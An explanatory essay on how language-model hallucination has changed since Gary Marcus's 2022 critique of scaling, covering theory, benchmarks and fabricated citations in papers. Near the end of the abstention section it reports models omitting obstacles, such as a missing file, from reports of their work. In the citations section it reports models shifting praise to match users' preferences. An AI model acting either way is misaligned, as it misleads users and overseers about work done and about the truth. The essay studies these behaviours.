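# Hallucination and Unreliability in Language Models Since Marcus's 2022 Essay

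## What the essay claimed and what would count against it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. The network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the program's outputs fit the examples. This technique is called deep learning when the network has many layers. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, brought language models into wide use. It also made people familiar with these models' tendency to produce falsehoods in the same fluent, confident prose as facts. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible false statement presented as true in a model's output.

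Some months before ChatGPT, Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that bigger networks would not fix faults of this kind. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and the founder of a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He has also testified to the US Senate alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (The Star, *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, 2025). The magazine Nautilus published the essay on 10 March 2022, and several of the field's leaders laughed at it. Marcus recalled in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that Altman had asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus suspects that few people read past the essay's title.

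The essay makes at least three claims. The first is an observation that the models of the day had become more fluent as they grew, but no more trustworthy. The second is a prediction that size alone will not produce AI fit for high-stakes uses or for cases unlike its training data. The third is a remedy, which is that builders must add symbol manipulation, the rule-following computation that ordinary software does. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

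### The terms of the dispute

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, which papers from 2022 usually call fine-tuning, engineers train it further on examples, ratings or rewards that shape how it answers and reasons. Pure scaling means improving a model only by adding parameters, data and computation.

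The case for pure scaling rests on the "scaling laws" of Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who found in 2020 that a network's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as size, data and computation grow. Gwern went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that networks also generalize better and show new abilities as they grow. Marcus objected that predicting the next word is not the same as comprehension, and that the curves are observed regularities that may stop holding.

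A model's hallucination rate depends on whether we count the questions where it abstains, for instance by writing "I don't know". If it attempts 40 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong, its hallucination rate is 10% of all questions or 25% of attempted ones, and both figures are valid. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. A reliable system gives correct results consistently, across repeated runs and changed conditions, and not just on average.

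### The observation: more fluent, no more trustworthy

One of the essay's examples comes from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, a 2020 article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They tested GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI announced that year. They gave it a short story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead."

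Davis and Marcus also reported that GPT-3 got this right when they recast the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous and safe mixtures. They complained that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a fair point about reliability, and a better one than the joke about juice. The example is weak evidence about scale, though, because OpenAI had not given the pair access and a colleague ran only a small number of prompts for them.

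Single examples also become outdated. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, described putting an old nonsense question to a newer GPT-3, which now gave the same sensible reply every time. The title suggests that the company may have patched the failures that critics publicized. Distinguishing such patches from a general improvement requires error rates over many new questions.

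For broader evidence, Marcus cited two papers. One, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), described Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models of the same family. All six were trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same dataset, so differences between them mainly reflect size and the computation that goes with it. Marcus took the paper as a sign that scaling was faltering on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

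The paper's results on truthfulness mostly point the other way. Its main test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of common misconceptions. Larger models in earlier families, including GPT-3's, had done worse on it than smaller ones, apparently because they imitated human misconceptions better, but the Gopher models improved with size. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where random guessing would score 22.6%.

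| Parameters | Original question format, no worked examples | Answer choices shown, no worked examples | Answer choices shown, ten worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 22.5 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| 7.1 billion | 25.3 | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| 280 billion | 27.3 | 29.5 | 43.7 |

These scores are poor, and a model that picks the wrong answer more than half the time is not a reliable source. But the scores rise with scale.

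A fact-checking test called FEVER gave Marcus better support. The models had to label claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Without being shown evidence, Gopher separated supported claims from refuted ones with 78% accuracy, and larger models did better than smaller ones. But performance at separating refuted claims from those lacking enough information stopped improving at around one billion parameters. Rae and colleagues concluded that larger models stored more facts but did not reliably identify when they lacked the information to answer.

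Marcus read the paper correctly on reasoning. It said it was "unlikely that *scale* alone will lead to performance breakthroughs" in some kinds of mathematics and logic. The toxicity results were mixed, since larger models gave more toxic responses to toxic prompts but were no more toxic when unprompted.

The essay's line about fluency and trust summarizes the other paper, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which presented a family of Google dialogue models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. The paper measured "groundedness" as the percentage of responses that authoritative sources can support, counting only responses that make claims about the outside world. Its abstract reports that scaling alone improved safety and factual grounding less than it improved quality. But its results section reports that groundedness rose with model size, perhaps because larger models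 can memorize more uncommon facts, while safety barely changed. "No more trustworthy" is therefore too strong a summary, at least for facts.

Marcus also left out the paper's main result, that post-training and outside sources improved factual grounding. Google's researchers paid crowdworkers to check LaMDA's claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator, and trained the model to do the same. The model drafts a reply, queries these tools, and revises the draft using the results. In one exchange, LaMDA's draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, whose career was over before her first solo exhibitions. The searches found no support for this, and the model replaced it with a sourced remark about her practice of Japanese flower arrangement.

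With this training, 73.2% of LaMDA's responses that made claims about the outside world had support in known sources, but crowdworkers with the same tools did considerably better. Thoppilan and colleagues added that a source can be wrong and that their progress was limited to simple questions of fact.

Confirming the observation would require a family of models that differ only in scale, in which the larger models are more fluent but make false statements at the same rate. A lower rate in the larger models would refute it. By that standard, the essay's own two sources are already evidence against the claim that truthfulness does not improve with scale. Both are consistent with a milder claim, that truthfulness improves with scale much more slowly than fluency does. LaMDA's gains from tools are not evidence for or against either claim, because they did not come from size.

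### The prediction: pure scaling will not be enough

Marcus's forecast was about jobs such as driving and radiology, where one error can kill someone, and about situations unlike anything in the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. A related difficulty is compositional generalization, which means solving problems that combine familiar parts in new ways.

His pessimism goes back to experiments from 1998, which he described in an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*. He trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers in binary. The networks handled new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate well between training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. If that holds for today's far larger networks, more training data would leave fewer unfamiliar cases but would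 not eliminate them.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the best-known reply, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022). GPT-3 had done better than GPT-2 on the sort of question Marcus liked to ask, and Alexander saw no reason why the improvement should stop short of human level. He put the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He thought nobody would infer from the child's mistakes that the child lacked some essential mental ability. In *My Bet* (2022) he had already complained of a cycle in which critics find a failure, a bigger model fixes it, and the critics find another.

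Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Since both sides expected the same result, the bet could not have decided between their views. Because errors are easy to find, a useful test would measure how often they occur, how bad they are, and whether they cluster in unfamiliar cases.

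The prediction would gain support if models improved only by scaling kept failing on problems absent from their training data, at rates too high for a hospital or carmaker to accept, even as their average scores rose. It would be false if scale alone produced a system as dependable as a competent professional on both unusual and routine cases. Either result is now hard to obtain because the leading companies no longer rely on pure scaling. Marcus takes their change of method as vindication, and it is some evidence that the returns from scaling had fallen. But a company may also switch because another method is cheaper, even if pure scaling could still have worked.

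### The remedy: adding symbols

Marcus uses "symbol manipulation" to mean representing things with codes and operating on those codes with general rules. His example is school algebra. Given *x* = *y* + 2 and *y* = 12, a program binds *y* to 12, adds 2 and returns 14. The procedure works for any value of *y*, including values nobody has tried, whereas his small networks could not generalize this way to odd numbers.

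Marcus wanted to keep neural networks but join them to explicit rules, code or logic in hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems. His essay argued that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, that symbols handle complex reasoning more dependably, and that engineers can inspect and formally verify them. He pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example because it combined a network with a classical search through possible moves.

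A good test would compare a hybrid with a similar network that lacks the symbolic part. If the hybrid is much more reliable and loses its advantage when engineers remove the rules, that supports the essay's remedy. If a network with no explicit rules or outside tools becomes just as reliable, symbols aren't necessary for that level of reliability.

What counts as symbolic is hard to decide. In his 2024 review of the essay, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus credited retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering, with importing symbolic techniques. By that standard, LaMDA was an early success for his remedy, though he had cited its paper only for the weakness of scaling. A year later, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months … have vindicated "Deep learning is hitting a wall"* (2025), he extended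 the credit to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its makers used fixed rules to check some answers. Those rules grade the model during training, and the finished model is still a neural network. If that is neurosymbolic, it is hard to imagine a modern system that would count against him. Marcus could fail a test that required the symbolic part to run while the system answers, as AlphaGo's search runs while it plays.

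### How hallucination became the central charge

Marcus's 2022 essay described unreliability, misinformation and "authoritative nonsense", such as a claim that eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation. It did not use the word "hallucination", although Thoppilan and colleagues had already used the verb "hallucinate" in discussing earlier work on search.

In his March 2024 scorecard, Marcus went through the essay almost line by line and marked most of it "still true". He allowed that scaling had "undeniably helped" and said he would slightly soften the title. He kept the charge that the models fabricate nonsense, still without using the word "hallucination". In a post later that year, he wrote that "reliability is still a dream", listed hallucinations among the problems "still with us", and dated his warnings about them to 2001.

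By February 2025, Marcus was giving hallucinations and reasoning errors the most prominence, describing them as the weaknesses he had foreseen. His evidence included a paper on tariffs, written with OpenAI's research tool Deep Research, in which many of the numbers were apparently made up. In Fortune the same month, he described a confident answer from Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, about an earthquake in Montana that never happened. These cases show that models still hallucinated, but not whether they did so less often. His one real concession that month was that he had not anticipated in the essay how well a system like Deep Research might work.

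In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) returned to the broader term, repeating that language models lack reliability. He cited studies in which companies saw little return on their AI spending. Financial return is at best an indirect measure of reliability, because a company can lose money on a reliable tool or profit from a flawed one. He also granted that "there is an argument that things are improving", but replied that the improvement may not come fast enough to justify the trillions invested. That objection is different from, and weaker than, his 2022 doubt that scaling would bring trustworthy AI at all.

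### Two meanings of "deep learning"

Much of the disagreement comes from the term "deep learning" in the essay's title, which can mean either pure scaling or any system built around a neural network, whatever training and tools surround it. Pure scaling could hit a wall without these broader systems hitting one.

In recent years Marcus has relied on the narrow meaning. In 2025 he said a key claim of the essay was that pure scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can't reason*, he likewise took the end of gains from model and data size as confirming the essay's core. Yet in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, written for Communications of the ACM, he said the essay's central motivation was that networks fail to generalize beyond their training data, which is a criticism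 of the networks themselves. The 2022 text also supports the broad meaning. In it, he called deep learning "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI would need, and the answer about socks came from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had already improved by post-training. A friendlier reading in Big Think takes the wall to mean missing abilities such as planning and reliability, not a forecast that progress would stop.

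Defenders of scaling can shift between stronger and weaker claims as easily as Marcus can. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* distinguishes the view that today's standard network design only needs to be made larger from looser views that allow a different design or some extra ingredient.

Alexander is one of the few participants who gave separate probabilities for the different meanings. He gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted general intelligence would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that this would happen without deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems of the kind Marcus favors, and a 40% chance that it would happen with no further paradigm shift, beyond necessities such as sensors and longer inputs. So the essay's most prominent critic thought its narrow claim was more likely right than wrong, but firmly disagreed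 with the broad one.

Both sides can therefore cite the same result. Suppose a company keeps its model the same size, changes the post-training, and halves the model's false statements without attaching a search engine or calculator. This would not count against the claim about pure scaling, since nothing was scaled, but it would be some evidence against the claim that neural networks cannot become trustworthy without symbols.

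## False statements: why models make them and whether training has reduced them

Whether post-training alone could halve a model's false statements depends on why the model makes them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers separate explanations for why pre-training produces false statements and why post-training fails to remove them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The paper proves a theorem about pre-training, but its explanation for post-training is a plausible argument about incentives that the researchers did not test by experiment.

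### How pre-training produces errors

The theorem starts from the idea that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Picture a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are errors picked at random. The task is to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every possible statement a probability. Let |*E*| be the number of plausible errors and |*V*| the number of valid statements. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, we count that as the label "valid". Kalai and colleagues proved that

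error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cutoff and the share of the training data that does.

The model can misclassify a statement in the quiz by placing an error above the cutoff or a valid statement below it. Each error above the cutoff has more than 1/|*E*| of the model's probability, so together these errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of all errors. For valid statements below the cutoff, the argument depends on calibration. A calibrated model gives statements below the cutoff the same total probability as the training data does. Valid statements can account for only a little of that probability, since each has at most 1/|*E*|, so errors must account for the rest. The factor of two appears because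 valid statements and errors each make up half the quiz.

Pre-training tends to make *δ* small because it will raise or lower all the probabilities above the cutoff if doing so would improve the model's predictions. The other correction is also small for many facts, such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. To estimate how often a model will face an unseen fact, Kalai and colleagues used a method from Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model (one that has had only pre-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the theorem's allowances for chance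 and for the number of possible dates lower that figure by only about one percentage point. The number of facts seen once indicates how many other facts the model never saw, and the model may still get the ones it saw once right.

An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gave a similar bound but left out users' questions and the option of answering "I don't know". As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the earlier paper also counts any statement that the source documents could contain as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 version can define errors as false statements instead.

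The newer bound gives Marcus some support. Adding parameters cannot supply a birthday that was never in the data, and adding data helps only if rare facts then appear more often. But the proof covers any method that learns to match the distribution of its training text, not just neural networks, so it is not evidence of a defect specific to deep learning.

Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives words in chunks, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and got the right answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues concluded that V3 was simply a poorer model for the task. Better training can fix this kind of error, but a model that doesn't know someone's birthday needs new information.

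### Why a model that can abstain need not hallucinate

The theorem applies to base models that match their training data, which a finished product need not do. Kalai and colleagues gave the trivial counterexample of a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates. This doesn't violate the bound because *δ* is large, meaning that the program's output looks nothing like ordinary text.

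That program is made of symbols, as Marcus would like, but a neural network could also learn to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading stands in the way, because developers who tune their models for tests that give little or no credit for "I don't know" are training them to guess. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for that answer and the tenth gave only partial credit.

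Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, guessing scores 0.6 points on average, so the model should guess. It should still guess if the chance is only 5%. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing at 60% scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating such a penalty in the question itself. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the matching penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 9 for 90%. They wanted these penalties in the main tests that companies compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of other tests rewarded bluffing.

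This remedy needs a calibrated model, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers. So the base model had the information needed for abstaining, and later training damaged it.

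### From avoiding questions to answering them wrongly

The early record fits this account. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Lexin Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and sorted their answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Newer models, which were larger and had more post-training, got more answers right. But they also avoided far fewer questions, and they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that older models had avoided. People checking the answers often missed the errors. Since size and post-training changed together in most of these models, the study is weak evidence about the effect of scale alone.

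In April 2025 OpenAI published a similar result about its own reasoning models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions and the smaller o4-mini to 48%, against 16% for the older o1. Many people took this as a sign that reasoning makes hallucination worse. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and o3 did also give more correct answers than o1, 59% against 47%. That explanation doesn't fit o4-mini, which gave fewer correct answers than o1, at 36%.

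Later system cards, the safety and performance reports that companies publish with new models, show better results. Aigazine summarized OpenAI's figures for prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with an AI grader checking the answers. The share of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of whole responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. Progress was uneven, and errors were much more likely in a whole response than in a single claim. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure. Each company chose its own questions and graders, so these figures cannot be used to compare the companies.

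### Counting wrong answers and abstentions

An independent testing firm, Artificial Analysis, runs a test that separates knowledge from willingness to guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described its original 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The firm reports three numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
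- The hallucination rate is the share of questions *not answered correctly* on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining or answering in part.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it fails to answer correctly, not out of all questions. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, an 86% rate means it gives wrong answers to 344 of the other 400. A model that gets 450 right and has a 4.2% rate gives wrong answers to only 23 of the remaining 550.

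When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. Days later Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in accuracy, but it almost never declined to answer and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025). The firm also found that accuracy closely tracks a model's number of parameters, which suggests that scale adds factual knowledge. The Gopher results from 2021 showed the same pattern.

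In June 2026 the reported hallucination rates were 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported a far lower figure for a new Google model, but that figure seems to belong to Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' own results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at its high reasoning setting.

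The June and November rates are also hard to compare because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a rate of 15% on the older set, but a month later its rate on the new set was 4%. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, barely moved, from 51% to 50%. A different choice of questions can therefore change one model's rate by a factor of nearly four and barely affect another's.

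All the models in the table were tested on the new version. Accuracy, rates and net scores come from the results page and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The other numbers are calculated from these and are approximate. The last column shows the net score if wrong answers were penalized 3 points instead of 1.

| Model | Right, per 1,000 questions | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 |
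|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 76% | 46 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 174 | 79% | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 93% | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 96% | 46 | 42 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, but Fable gives about ten times as many wrong answers. Which is better depends on how much harm an error does. Fable's extra knowledge may outweigh its errors for brainstorming quiz questions, but Argon is safer for drug doses. The official net score subtracts only 1 point for an error, so it still rewards guessing whenever an answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompts didn't mention the 3-point penalty, and some of these models might abstain more if they did.

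Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so memorization of the published questions probably does not explain the scores.

### Long answers with citations

A model can easily abstain when asked a short factual question, but people often ask for longer answers and then follow up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in this setting with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model reads each reply and writes a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. A grading system extracts individual claims, finds the cited sources, reads their full text where it can, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. For programming, it checks whole responses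 for invented packages and functions.

Hallucination rates on HalluHard were much higher than the error rates in OpenAI's system card. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which got 0.8% of claims wrong on ordinary prompts, had a hallucination rate of 53.8% on HalluHard without web search. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 60.0%. These rates are averages over the four subjects, based on the share of responses with hallucinations for programming and the share of checked claims that were hallucinated for the other three.

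Much of the gap comes from the questions, which ask for obscure details, and from the stricter standard, which counts a true claim as a hallucination if its cited source does not support it. The grader is also imperfect. It agreed with human judges on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%, and the comparison used only ten responses. Even allowing for grading mistakes, a rate above 50% is very high for answers about law and medicine that cite sources.

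Web search greatly reduced the rate on average, as LaMDA's results had suggested it would, to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But the rate was higher with search for GPT-5.2 Thinking on legal questions (35.6% against 33.5%) and for Opus 4.5 on programming (29.0% against 25.7%).

Search was better at helping models find real sources than at making them report those sources accurately. On research questions, it reduced the share of claims for which Opus failed to cite a correct source from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, the share of unsupported claims was still 51.6%. One reason these errors persisted is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from a search result. A real citation attached to an invented detail may be more dangerous than an invented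 citation, because a reader who checks only that the paper exists will be reassured.

The rate also fell with model size, from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5. Turning on reasoning lowered it to 64.8%, but more reasoning effort did not reliably lower it further, partly because longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the conversation.

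These scores are from February 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the newest models may do considerably better. Testing them would show whether Gemini 4's caution on short questions carries over to long answers. It may not, because Fan and colleagues found in a separate experiment that models abstained far more on short questions than in long replies. The models were also better at declining questions about artworks and papers that did not exist than about real but obscure ones. Training data usually contains traces of an obscure paper, which may be enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it correct.

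### Has hallucination fallen, or have models only become more cautious?

A skeptic could say that abstention only hides the problem. Gemini 4 Argon doesn't know more because it declines to answer, and someone who needed the answer still lacks it. The extreme case is MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that once had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on a leaderboard published by Artificial Analysis, though it was clearly not the most knowledgeable model of 2026. A company could lower its model's rate in the same way, by training it to refuse any difficult question.

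Accuracy and error counts together show whether a model makes fewer errors because it knows more or only because it abstains more, and both have happened recently. When a model only becomes more cautious, it abstains on questions it used to get wrong, and its number of right answers stays level or falls. That number rises when the model gains knowledge, because it correctly answers questions it used to get wrong or decline.

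OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is an example of the second. It replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) recorded an 8-point rise in accuracy and a fall in the hallucination rate from 60% to 54%. Together with the new model's net score of 42, these figures imply that right answers rose from about 540 to 620 per 1,000 questions and wrong ones fell from about 270 to 200. Abstentions hardly changed, so errors fell because the model got more questions right, not because it declined to answer more of them. Because the replacement came so quickly and at the same price, extra post-training is a likelier cause than a larger network.

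Argon was closer to the first pattern. On the older questions, it was 5 points less accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so it probably lost some right answers in keeping its error rate low. Carbon then recovered them, giving about 100 more right answers per 1,000 than Argon on the new questions and only about 25 more wrong ones.

Caution is useful when a model withholds answers it would have got wrong. Argon's full answers were right about 96% of the time, against 76% for Fable 5.1, so users have better grounds for trusting them. Random refusals would not raise accuracy in this way, because they would remove right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Argon must therefore have some usable signal of what it knows, which Kalai and colleagues said post-training should preserve. The result is also some evidence against the broad reading of Marcus's essay, since the improvement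 appears in answers to factual questions and nobody has shown that it depends on added symbolic rules. However, Argon did not fully answer half the questions, and Google has not published enough about Argon's design to show which part of its training produced the improvement.

Tests of this kind also miss misleading omissions. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user could therefore read a report in which every sentence is true and wrongly believe that the work was finished. The omissions were not due to a lack of knowledge, since Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second only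 to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

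## Errors that reach users

The number of uncaught errors can rise even as models' error rates fall, because it also depends on how much people use models, which versions they use, and what share of the mistakes someone catches. Suppose people ask a model for 10,000 references and it invents half of them. If they catch nine in ten of the 5,000 fakes, 500 go uncaught. Now suppose a better model invents only 2%, but people ask it for a million references and, because they trust it more, catch only half of the 20,000 fakes. Then 10,000 go uncaught, twenty times as many as before, although the error rate has fallen by a factor of 25.

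Fabricated citations are the easiest case to study, because a cited work either exists or does not.

### Fake citations in tests

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and then looked for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the citations were fake, and with GPT-4, 18% were, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that fabrication had become rare, though some models still invent citations. Turner (2026), in a commentary with the same title, interpreted their results as showing that the best models fabricate few or no citations.

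Queen and Zou re-tested this and 49 other widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect, where 1 means as strong as in the original paper and 0 means gone. They called a finding "expired" if the trend had fallen to 0.2 or less by the end of September 2026. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

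The expired findings were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or losing facts in the middle of a long document. The findings on hallucinations in niche subjects and invented software package names had weakened but not expired. Models' tendency to shift their praise to match the user's preference had become stronger. Because the trend line describes the whole group, a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in some models.

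Re-using the original prompts allows a direct comparison of old and new models, but it cannot show whether the improvement extends to other prompts. The originals have been public for years, and developers may have trained on them or on the complaints they provoked. A model can pass a famous letter-counting question by memorizing one answer. Memorization is harder for a literature review, because the model has to list real works, but a model could still pass by knowing the standard works on the few topics in the 2023 study.

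Tests with other prompts gave much worse results earlier in the year. *GhostCite* (2026) found that 13 models invented between 14% and 95% of their citations, and did so more often for recent and less prominent publications. Claude Opus 4.5 without web search also often failed to cite a correct source on HalluHard's questions about obscure research. Those results came out in February, before the newest models in Queen and Zou's study, so some of the gap may be due to progress, and the rest is probably due to harder questions. Testing the same new models on both the 2023 prompts and matching prompts about new topics would show how much each contributes.

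### Fake citations in published papers

Fake citations have become more common in published papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), which host papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a library of journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in large bibliographic databases, then searched Google Scholar for any they hadn't found. Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured the failure rate before ChatGPT and counted only the excess since then as hallucinated.

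By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. If the trend held until December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Most of the increase came from many papers that each had a small share of fake references.

The excess could include other kinds of fake references that became more common after 2022. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a separate audit whose researchers also named deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent research. That audit found a rise of more than twelvefold since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Language models are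 still the most likely main cause, because Zhao and colleagues found more missing references in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing.

Their total may be too low. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake title that other authors copied could pass. They also could not detect when a real paper was cited for claims it does not contain.

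The audit is consistent with Queen and Zou's results because the two studies measured different shares. Queen and Zou looked at the citations a model writes, while the audit covered all references in papers, many of which people still find themselves. If 2% of references came from a model and a fifth of those were fake, 0.4% of all references would be fake, about what the audit found on arXiv. A fifth is plausible for that period, since GPT-4o invented nearly 20% of 176 references in one experiment described by Nature. Of the real references, 45% contained errors.

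The audit also covers an earlier period. Its data end in August 2025, about a year before Queen and Zou's newest models came out, and authors had often started the audited papers months earlier, using even older models. Use of language models was also growing. The steepest rise in fake references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that new tools for searching and assembling citations may explain the delay. Even if such a tool makes fewer mistakes per citation, it can add more fakes in total when authors use it to write whole bibliographies.

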